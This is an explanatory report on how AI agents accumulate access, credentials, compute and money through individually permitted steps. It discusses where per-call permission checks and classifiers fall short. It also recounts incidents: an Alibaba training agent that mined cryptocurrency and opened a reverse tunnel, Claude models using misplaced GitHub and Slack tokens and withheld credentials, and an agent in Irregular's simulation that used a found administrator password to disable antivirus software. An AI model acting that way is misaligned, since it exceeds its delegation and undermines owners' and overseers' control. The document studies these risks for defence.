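# How AI agents acquire access, credentials, computing power and money through individually permitted steps

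## What a permission check sees and what it misses

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run code, call web services, edit files or send messages. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, which requires giving them access to real systems. Agents hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give the holder certain rights) and start programs on rented computers, and some can spend money. An agent's holdings are everything it can use at a given moment, including credentials, computing power, money, accounts and any helper agents. Holdings tend to grow as an agent works. Their growth over many actions, over several runs (a run is one attempt at one task) or across a group of cooperating agents is called aggregate acquisition. It can go well past what anyone intended, even when software has approved every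 step.

The usual safeguard is a permission check, a rule or reviewer that allows or blocks each action when the agent proposes it. These checks prevent much harm, but they have trouble limiting what an agent acquires in total because it acts in separate steps, each of which may be permitted.

### How an agent acts, and where the check sits

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the harness, the software around the model that turns this text into action. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, the result goes back to the model as input, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

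Most passes through the loop contain a tool call. The harness gives the model a list of tools and their arguments, the model writes a structured request (for example, to start a job with a particular program and number of processors), and the host software executes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the basic unit for deciding what an agent may do, because that is where a plan turns into an effect on the outside world. The range of possible effects is wide. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

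Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents a typical check. When its coding agent, Claude Code, requests a tool, the software takes the request through six steps. First come hooks, small programs supplied by the operator, any of which can deny the call. Deny rules then block matching calls, and ask rules send matching calls to the operator's own approval function, often a prompt to a person. The fourth step applies a general mode. One mode approves ordinary file edits, and another approves nearly everything that reaches this step. Allow rules then approve matching calls, and anything still undecided goes to the approval function. Anthropic stresses that the software, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt affect what the agent attempts but not what the software allows.

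The rules match the tool name, command text, file path or parameter value of the current call. When an agent joins several commands on one line, Claude Code checks each command separately and requires all of them to pass. The rules don't keep a tally across calls, though an operator could write a hook that does, since a hook is an ordinary program. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe inspecting each call separately as the dominant safeguard for agents. This approach treats a sequence as approved if every step in it was approved, an inference they prove unsound.

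### Permission and delegation

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission from delegation. Technical permission means that the platform will not stop an action, and access-control software enforces it. Delegation is what a person or organisation actually assigned to the agent, and only process, review and convention enforce it.

Let *P* be the set of actions the system permits an agent to take, and *D* the part of *P* that its instructions assign to it. Kanchi uses the term "delegated-scope violation" for any state-changing action that is in *P* but outside *D*. "Overreach" is a plainer and broader term. It also covers actions outside *P*, where an agent goes beyond its assignment by getting around a barrier.

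An agent's account commonly permits more than its task requires. On a platform for building and releasing software, the account may be able to cancel any job in the project, while the agent's ticket covers a single release. People's access also extends beyond their assigned work. If an engineer restarts a production service that belongs to a different team, and nobody requested it, colleagues will treat this as an incident although the software allowed it.

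Kanchi, who also tested how often models act within this gap, argues that better configuration will not close it. Platforms grant permissions by role, and roles change slowly, while assignments change by the hour and no organisation rewrites its access policies for every ticket. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful, and describe research systems that narrow an agent's tools at each step or derive a set of permissions from the wording of the task. They concede that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user meant. So even on their view, *P* shrinks towards *D* without reliably reaching it. They find that the two are still far apart in the access systems of the large cloud providers, where the service that receives a request gets the agent's identity but no record of the task that justifies the request or of the person behind it.

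Kanchi's definition is too narrow for studying what agents acquire because it covers only actions that change something. An agent that reads a file containing a password obtains the password without changing anything.

Some newer checks try to judge delegation as well as permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives the reason: users who had to approve each action accepted 93% of the prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and blocks actions the user did not authorise. Under its instructions, a request to "clean up old branches" does not cover a mass deletion on the shared server, because the agent chose that interpretation itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode has been the default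 for new sessions on several subscription plans since 14 August 2026.

In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The sample of 52 is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but mistakenly treated an earlier remark or approval from the user as consent to it.

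The classifier has more history than a fixed rule does because its input includes the agent's earlier calls, but it still decides only on the next action. Anthropic strips tool outputs from that input so that hostile text in them cannot sway the verdict. A new access token arrives as a tool output, so the input includes the agent's request for the token but not what the agent received. Anthropic describes a running count of refusals, with the software stopping the agent and calling in a person after three in a row or twenty in total. It describes no similar count of what the agent has been able to collect.

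### The reporting agent

In a hypothetical case, a manager asks an agent to speed up the company's nightly sales report. The agent is allowed to start computing jobs that use up to 4 GPUs each (GPUs are the processors that do most heavy numerical work) and to create access tokens for the company's systems. It splits the report into ten parts and starts a 4-GPU job for each. It also creates three tokens, one each for the sales database, the file store and the job scheduler, and keeps them after the work is finished. Every request passes the permission check, but together they give the agent 40 GPUs while the jobs run and lasting access to three systems.

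If job *i* uses *g*ᵢ GPUs, the check tests whether *g*ᵢ ≤ 4, without counting the agent's other jobs. The agent's holding is the sum of the *g*ᵢ over all jobs running at that moment. With *n* jobs running, the sum can reach 4*n*, and the check doesn't limit *n*. The check would return the same ten approvals if the ten jobs ran one after another, although the agent would then never hold more than 4 GPUs at once.

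GPUs go back to the common pool when a job ends, but a token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it. A later run with an unrelated assignment may therefore find tokens from the earlier task still in place.

The agent may not have overreached with the GPUs. A manager who needs the report by six in the morning might gladly pay for 40 GPUs for twenty minutes, but object strongly to paying for a week of them. The tokens are harder to defend, because it is hard to see what part of the assignment they serve once the report runs faster.

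Kanchi's two sets do not resolve this either, because they classify actions one at a time. Starting a 4-GPU job for the report belongs to *D*, and the seventh such job is the same kind of action as the first, so no single start can be identified as the violation. An assignment can express a limit like "no more than three jobs at once" only if it also covers sequences and totals, and "Speed up the report" sets no such limit.

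The agent in the example doesn't need a bad motive. An agent that is only trying to shorten the report ends up with the same resources as one that is collecting them for another purpose, and the permission check returns the same results for both.

### Four ways a total escapes the check

The ten jobs are a case of **repetition**. A limit on the size of each request doesn't limit the number of requests. Repetition can also happen across runs, so an agent that creates one lasting token a night has thirty after a month. The obvious remedy is to count requests, and some designs do. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a task contract sets how many times an agent may use an action and on what. The user's limits and the application's limits have separate counters, so if the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the monitor rejects the second email.

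Approvals can accumulate in the same way as processors. When a user of Claude Code answers a prompt about a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures, for several agent products, the share of actions that would need approval from a fresh start but go through silently because of approvals saved during earlier harmless tasks. That share rises fast in products that reuse approvals broadly and more slowly in those that match them more finely. The user did give each approval, but may never have considered their combined effect.

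Permitted steps can add up without repetition when an agent uses a **combination of rights**. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A company may have good reason to allow both, but together they can let the agent send the file outside the company. The reporting agent has a similar pair of rights. It may create tokens and start jobs, so it can start a job that has its own token and keeps working after the agent's run ends. An agent can also accumulate knowledge by combining rights. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location history, email and contacts can infer relationships between people that none of the four sources discloses.

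*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the grant to an agent should list forbidden pairs of actions as well as permitted actions, and that an agent receiving work from another should be bound by both agents' prohibitions. This works for pairs that somebody has thought of, but a complete list is hard to write because even twelve kinds of action make 66 pairs and 220 triples.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for cases where an agent makes a series of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of authorisation. Unlike older forms of privilege escalation, in which an intruder exploits a software flaw to obtain rights, it involves no flaw that could be repaired. Chu uses "capability creep" for the related process in which an agent accumulates, call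 by call, more permissions or access than any single task requires.

The survey classes both as attacks, in which an adversary steers the agent. The definition itself does not require an adversary, and it fits the reporting agent as it stands, provided that 40 GPUs and three lasting tokens exceed what the manager intended. The intended scope is the delegation, and a check that works from *P* alone cannot compute it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls such a violation cumulative, because it can be recognised only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorisation. They judge that existing mechanisms are weakest at limiting aggregation, and they describe breaches of that limit as "invisible to per-call authorization".

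An agent may also gain by **borrowing another principal's rights**. A principal is a person, agent or service that holds rights and to which a system attributes actions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company's staff had given it the right to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing records were lost.

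Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file. In attempts to patch the rules, every clause that opened files in one situation created holes in programs that had been secure, every restriction broke legitimate programs, and the condition for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a right to the billing file that the user did not have.

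An agent can be the confused deputy. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies because they do not firmly separate instructions from data. An order hidden in an email reaches the model in the same form as an order from its user. Surapani and colleagues describe such a case. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but leaves out the condition that the job was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

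The agent can also borrow another program's access. Suppose the reporting agent has no right to the payroll records, but an internal analytics service does, and the service runs any query that a company tool submits. The agent requests labour costs broken down by person and receives them. Both permission checks pass, because the agent is allowed to call the service and the service is allowed to read the database. A list of the agent's own rights would understate its access, since it would leave out everything that programs with more access do at its request.

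Even a check that adds up each agent's resources misses accumulation **spread across agents**. If the reporting agent is capped at 8 GPUs in total and can call on four helpers with the same cap, the five can together hold 40 while each stays within its limit. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as a question to settle before deployment, and studies how permissions held by different agents in a company may combine across departments and security domains. One failure that concerns Reid and colleagues is that populations of agents acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses" and that no principal approved.

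When one agent delegates to another, it also becomes harder to tell who asked for what. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so any task it is given looks fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the handoff, while it is still clear that an agent, not the user, chose the task. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

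### Three questions for each case

An agent that breaks into a system calls for a stronger barrier, while one that uses access it already had calls for some way of judging its steps as a whole. Accounts of incidents often fail to distinguish the two. It helps to ask what the agent gained, which steps the system allowed, and which steps went beyond the delegation or broke the law. The reporting agent gained the use of 40 GPUs and three tokens, and the system allowed all thirteen of its requests. Keeping the tokens arguably went beyond the delegation, though it broke no law.

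Most real incidents mix permitted and forbidden steps, and Kanchi describes three. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, had accessed real systems that their instructions had put off limits and had compromised three outside organisations. The same month OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General is investigating. In the third case, an agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, a coding tool with millions of users, used the same credentials as the process that releases the software. Attackers took control of the agent through planted instructions, and an unauthorised package was released under Cline's name.

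Kanchi reads each case as an agent using access that it technically had but was never meant to use. This fits the Cline credentials well, but the other two incidents less well. An open network route makes a system reachable, but the owners of the compromised systems had granted no permission, and escaping a test environment is a breach whatever the agent holds afterwards. Such steps are objectionable on their own, without adding up everything the agent has acquired. The Cline credentials, however, were valid, and only a comparison with the agent's one small task shows that they gave it far too much access.

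## An agent in training that used its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency

In December 2025, a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a paper about ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other multi-step work. *Let It Flow* mostly describes software and training methods, but it also briefly reports that an agent, while practising on assigned tasks, opened a connection to an outside machine and used the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which none of the tasks called for. Mining means running long calculations that help maintain a cryptocurrency's records, in return for new coins.

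The passage drew little attention for two months. Then, according to TechRound, the researcher Alexander Long posted a screenshot of it on X. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* brought the story to a wide audience in March 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to old warnings that powerful AI systems would seek power whatever their goals. The team's own account is short and does not settle the agent's motive.

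### From the firewall alerts to the agent

The team trains ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and restricts each one's network access. The agent's harness can also inspect tool calls before they run and intercept destructive commands.

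The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from any of these controls. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a badly set rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes recorded the agent starting the tool calls and programs that led to the traffic.

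The logs provide most of the evidence, because the matching times are weaker evidence than they may seem. If 1,000 agents are working and each independently runs code in one minute out of a hundred, at least one agent is running code in more than 99.9% of all minutes. Almost any alert would then coincide with an agent's activity, whatever caused it. The match is much stronger evidence if the team also traced each alert to one sandbox, but the team doesn't report doing so or give counts of alerts or episodes.

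### What the agent gained and what the system allowed

The agent gained computing time for mining and a reverse tunnel to an outside machine. A reverse tunnel is a connection that a machine inside a network opens to one outside, allowing the outside machine to reach back in. A firewall that screens only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent may also have gained money, but the team does not report whether the mining produced any coins or who controlled the wallet that would have received them.

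The agent's job was to run code, and no control prevented it from starting the mining or opening the tunnel. The team describes the GPUs as "provisioned", meaning already assigned to the work, and calls the mining an unauthorised repurposing. If the agent's sandbox included those GPUs, running a program on them was permitted and only the purpose was wrong. But the team also writes that the behaviour went beyond the bounds of the intended sandbox. If the agent had to leave its sandbox to reach the GPUs, it crossed a barrier before the mining began.

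The agent's probing of the internal network is easier to classify. It violated the security policy, and even a single failed attempt would have done so. The team reports attempts but does not say that any succeeded. The tunnel and the mining also went beyond the assigned tasks, and the team saw a clear legal and reputational risk in the mining.

If the GPUs belonged to the sandbox, this case differs from that of the hypothetical reporting agent, which accumulated 40 GPUs through many small requests. An agent that mines on GPUs it already has does not increase its GPU count. It uses the owner's computing time to produce coins for whoever holds the wallet. A limit on totals would therefore have to cover money and outside connections as well as GPUs to detect any growth.

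### Testing the phrase "instrumental side effects"

The team explains the events as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization". The word "instrumental" suggests instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took steps against this. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, a system that designs bridges and one that searches for new drugs could both benefit from more computing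 power and money.

The thesis describes a tendency, and a particular acquisition may still serve no goal. Acquiring more resources is instrumentally useful only if it raises an agent's chance of reaching its goal by enough to outweigh the time and risk involved. In ROME's reinforcement learning, a run earned a positive reward only if it passed all of the task's unit tests, which are short programs that check whether software works. Coins do not help code pass a test, and mining takes processor time away from the task. An agent could in principle spend the coins on something useful, but the team reports no purchase and writes that the task did not require the behaviour. The term "side effects" therefore fits the published facts better than "instrumental" does.

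Some press reports made claims that do not appear in the team's account of the incident. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presented the mining as a way to get a high score, and TechRound wrote that extra computing power and network access had improved the agent's reward.

Training can also make a useless action more likely without any plan on the agent's part. ROME's training method builds on REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the model after each run in proportion to *R*(τ)∇log π(τ), where τ is the run, *R*(τ) its reward, and π(τ) the probability that the model produces that run. A positive reward raises the probability of every action in the run, including those that contributed nothing. ROME's version splits the run into chunks, each ending in a tool call, and can give more credit to chunks near the end, which reduces the problem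 without removing it. The effect on an irrelevant action averages out to zero over a very large number of runs, but over a smaller number the action may happen to appear mostly in successful runs, so the model learns to repeat it. This could explain why mining persisted, but not how it started. Live Science suggests that the training data may have included material on mining.

Evidence of an instrumental motive is stronger where the acquisition served the task. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a safety report from September 2024, describes a hacking test in which o1 had to retrieve hidden text from a program in a container, a closed-off environment on a host computer. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. While looking for the cause, o1 found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the software managing the containers, and it used that access to get the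 text. OpenAI considered this benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting, but also saw key elements of instrumental convergence, since the model had gathered more resources once the assigned goal proved impossible. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports a more recent example, in which the model took practice tokens of a cryptocurrency. The assigned work gives an obvious reason for the acquisition in both cases, while nobody has identified one in the ROME case.

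*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether usefulness drives such behaviour by giving ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task the shortcut was to submit a GPU job under a more privileged account, and in another it was to take a different team's cloud credits. Each task had eight versions, which varied factors such as monitoring, permission and the usefulness of the shortcut. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Blocking the official route, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the basic version. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

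These results support the view that some models break rules because this helps them finish a task. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental behaviour" to describe only the observed action, without claiming a cause, because ambiguous instructions or learned associations can produce the same action. The Alibaba team had no comparable set of controlled variations.

### Explanations that remain open

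An outsider may have been involved. A commenter on *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an attacker trying to get in. On this theory, the agent installed a software package whose malicious code opened the tunnel and started the mining. The theory fits the timing, since the traffic would begin when the agent ran code. It also fits the team's statement that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic, because installing a package is such a step. The team quotes no commands that would rule this out and does not identify the outside machine.

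The task itself may have suggested mining. After the story spread, the X account FutureLab2025 posted an explanation that readers shared as a follow-up from Alibaba. According to the post, the model was assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process for the exercise. If so, the mining was a misguided attempt at the assigned work rather than an attempt to make money. But the post is hard to reconcile with the paper. The post describes a strictly isolated sandbox with no outside effects, while the paper reports violations in several runs and a connection to an external address.

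The agent may not have been ROME. *Let It Flow* describes the incident in its part on preparing training data, and the team used other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, to produce example runs for ROME to learn from. But the team refers to reinforcement learning records and attributes the behaviour to that stage of training, which suggests the agent was ROME.

Details the team has not published could narrow the possibilities. A wallet known from earlier malware would point to an outside attacker. A wallet the agent created during the run would suggest that it meant to keep the coins, while an address copied from a public tutorial would suggest imitation. The amount mined would help distinguish a brief simulation from sustained use of the GPUs. With full logs, investigators could check whether the agent wrote the mining commands itself, although a model's written reasoning does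 not always reliably explain why it acted.

Logs alone might not establish the cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuild reported incidents offline, pair each with a control version that lacks only the suspected cause, and compare how often agents do harm in each version. Across 108 such rebuilds, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause present and in at most 1% without it. The collection excludes incidents on research prototypes, but researchers could apply the same method to the Alibaba case. One comparison would give the same tasks to the model before and after reinforcement learning, and another would remove any suspect software package. Wang and colleagues also corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually because a number, a date or a model's name was wrong,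 which is a reason for caution about retellings of the ROME story.

### What the team changed

The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It searched its logs for similar behaviour and sorted the problems into three groups: safety and security, controllability (keeping to the limits people set), and trustworthiness (behaving openly and leaving a record that others can check). It then built a system that adds hazards to otherwise ordinary tasks. One code-editing task, for example, subtly steers the agent towards changing protected system files as a quick way to finish. Other hazards are in the instructions, the code the agent works on or the descriptions of its tools. The team produced example runs of these tasks that avoid the hazards, to use in later training.

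The team's account of the incident gives no figures on whether this reduced the behaviour. Axios and Live Science report that the researchers also tightened ROME's restrictions, but the team's account describes no change to network rules or to the agent's access to GPUs.

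## Credentials that agents found while doing ordinary work

Nobody has worked out how ROME's coins could have helped with its assigned tasks. Many other reported acquisitions are easier to explain. An agent needs a login to finish its job, and somebody has left one where the agent can read it. The agent may then gain much more access than the job needs, because a credential gives access to everything its owner can reach.

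### METR's catalogue

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For this pilot study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

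METR adds incidents to its catalogue as it finds them, but the count was 44 in June 2026 and apparently hasn't changed since. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave 44 after the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no new edition. So the catalogue seems to omit the incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards.

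Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what the companies' models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents come from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent, and METR believes that most of these incidents happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them: 13 from Claude Mythos Preview's card, seven from Claude Opus 4.7's and one from Claude Opus 4.6's. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the pilot study shared the last two incidents anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

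In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, such as by acquiring or using resources it was not meant to have. This is narrower than acting beyond the delegation, which an agent can do unknowingly. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the task's bounds, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, had the companies applied it.

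An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents it graded come from its own system card, which is awkward even if the scores are fair. The difficulty measure also works poorly for found credentials, because reading a password in an open file takes no skill. Such an incident would score low within its tier even if the password opened all of the company's systems.

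The catalogue shows what kinds of incidents happen, but not how often they happen or which company's models are worse. Anthropic supplied nearly half the incidents because it published detailed accounts, while companies that publish none are missing from the public part of the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Companies in the pilot study could also withdraw silently or have non-public details removed. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

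### Tokens borrowed to finish a task

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases in which the model used tokens it had not been given. Both happened while Anthropic staff were trying out late training versions of the model in their own work.

In one case, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model was not logged in and could have asked the user to log in, but it searched an internal system instead and found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there. It was aware that the token belonged to a different user and used it anyway.

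In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, the company's messaging service, on the computer where it was running. It used the token to ask a question-answering bot in a public channel, and the message went out from its user's account. Anthropic notes that it had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer.

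A third case from the same trial involved a restricted feature instead of a credential. The model used part of an internal tool in a clearly unsupported way, which required turning on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for something else would be fired. The software accepted the setting, so that warning was the only barrier. Anthropic does not describe the model's task.

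Anthropic learned of such behaviour mainly by inviting staff to report anything concerning or surprising, which produced hundreds of observations. It also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, review about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. The review found further occasional cases of "aggressively acquiring authentication tokens", but Anthropic doesn't say how many. If a model takes a token in a single action, a 10% sample has about a one in ten chance of including that action, and otherwise a person has to notice it. METR took only one incident from this card, although the card describes both token cases and several other reckless acts. METR's total therefore depends partly on how much detail a company provides.

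Anthropic reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and much more capable model, sometimes searched the resources available to them for Slack or GitHub credentials when they lacked the ones a task required. In several cases they examined low-level data about programs running on the same machine and obtained credentials that Anthropic had intentionally withheld. These included credentials for messaging services, systems that store source code, and Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. An API credential also gives access to computing power, because whoever holds it can run models on the owner's account. Anthropic does not report that the model did this. The model sometimes tried to get past obstacles after the software had explicitly warned it not to work around them.

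When its sandbox was too restrictive for the task, the same model sometimes tried to start a job with looser restrictions. In other rare cases, it started helper agents with broader permissions than its user probably intended. An inventory of the credentials that existed when the run began would miss this additional access, because it belongs to jobs or helpers created later.

Anthropic detected these patterns through an automated review of records after the event, so the review could not stop an agent from obtaining a credential. Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and the attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed. The rate per run could be much higher, because if a completion is a single response and a run takes 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% could mean an attempt in about 2% of runs. The share would be higher still among runs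 in which the agent lacks access it needs, because Anthropic found that attempts were most common in those situations and during outages or bugs.

Testing before internal release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic had held the model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while several teams examined it. In targeted tests, the model refused to help steal the company's most important cryptographic keys, even under pressure. But those tests used direct requests to help with theft, while in the later incidents the agent met an obstacle during an ordinary task. Anthropic also had difficulty reproducing long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests, and the worst behaviour appeared in such sessions.

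One of Anthropic's tests resembles the real cases more closely. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic altered simulated computer tasks so that the intended solution was impossible but an obviously unwanted shortcut was available, such as a credential that would get the agent past a login page. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 took such shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor but used other unapproved workarounds more often, even when its instructions discouraged them. In an updated version of the test, Mythos Preview took unapproved actions less often and responded better to instructions against them. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. It considers the final version greatly improved but not free of such behavior.

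### An administrator's password in a simulated company

The system cards describe real work but leave out most of the circumstances. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026 by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives much fuller records from a simulation. Irregular set up real servers and applications for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and built agents on publicly available models from leading developers. The agents had routine jobs: researching documents, maintaining file backups and drafting social media posts. Their instructions did not mention hacking or security.

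The backup agent took requests over Slack to fetch and store files. It could run commands on the backup server, but only inside a sandbox and from an account with few rights. Antivirus software protected the server. In the test, a user asked the agent to download a file from a web address. The experimenters had cast this user as an attacker and the file as malware, though the request looked ordinary. The antivirus software blocked the download. The agent tried to turn the software off, but its account lacked the right to do so. It then looked through the folder that held its tools and opened a script unrelated to downloads, which contained an administrator's password. It used the password to turn off the antivirus software and complete the download.

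The system permitted the agent to attempt the download and read the script. Its failed attempt to switch off the antivirus software was a violation, and using the administrator's password to do the same thing was a more serious one. The agent had also been refused twice by then, so it is hard to regard the password as something it had been given to use.

In the document scenario, a user asked for a fact from a restricted report on the company's wiki. The agent that searched the wiki had an ordinary login, met an "access denied" message and reported this to the agent in charge. That agent kept demanding results, and the searching agent eventually exploited a flaw in the wiki to pose as an administrator. Nobody had left an administrator's credential within reach, so this was a break-in. It shows how one agent can push another past a limit that the second had at first respected. The third scenario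 involved disclosing a password rather than acquiring one.

Irregular attributes much of this to phrases that developers often put in prompts to improve performance. The backup agent was told that downloads were "highly urgent and important" and that it should not accept errors for any reason. The lead agent in the document scenario was told not to take no for an answer and to make its helpers work creatively around obstacles. Such wording makes it harder to tell what the agents were authorized to do. An employee told to accept no errors would not normally conclude that the boss had approved using an administrator's password, but the instruction does conflict with stopping when antivirus software reports an error.

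Irregular does not report running the experiment without these phrases, so their effect is unmeasured. Controlled tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues suggest that obstacles may matter more than urgent wording. But Irregular's prompts were more insistent than the ones in those tests, and in one of its scenarios agents pressed each other.

Irregular does not give the number of runs or name the models. The password case comes from a single run. Irregular says an agent that met the antivirus block was very likely to refuse to continue, though in "some runs" it persisted. The study shows that a current model could do this without being told to, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Irregular also cites two incidents outside the laboratory. One is the GitHub case from Anthropic's system card, so it adds no new evidence. The other is based on a Reddit post from February 2026 about a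 coding agent that wanted to shut down a web server. When a login requirement prevented this, the agent found another way to get full administrator rights.

### Whether a readable credential is a permitted one

Irregular writes that agents of this kind "operate within the boundaries of what they are permitted to do". In the password case, this is true only in the sense that the system let the agent read the script and accepted the password. The administrator's rights belonged to another principal, and nobody had granted them to the agent.

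The difficulty is that "technical permission" can mean two things. It can mean the rights attached to the agent's own account, in which case the backup agent had no permission to disable the antivirus software, and the system notified it of this. It can also mean whatever the system won't prevent, in which case the agent had permission from the start, because the password was in a folder it could read. An administrator who reviews accounts sees what is permitted in the first sense, but the agent can do whatever is permitted in the second.

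Tokens make the two diverge easily because a service usually accepts a valid token from anyone who presents it. A token is like the capabilities that Hardy preferred, which are references that carry the right to use a file, but it is also text that any program able to read it can copy. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy relied on each program receiving only the references that someone meant it to have, and that condition fails when a token is left in the wrong place. The service may also record the token's owner as the author of whatever the agent does, which makes those actions harder to trace to the agent.

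There is a reasonable case for letting agents use some of the credentials they find. Programs routinely log in with credentials saved on a computer, and people who hand an agent their computer often expect it to use the logins already there. A rule against every credential the user hadn't mentioned would stop much normal work. The Slack case comes closest to this ordinary use, because the token was on a machine where the agent had broad permissions and the agent posted the message from the account of the person it was working for. But permission to work on someone's computer does not obviously include permission to post in public under that person's name.

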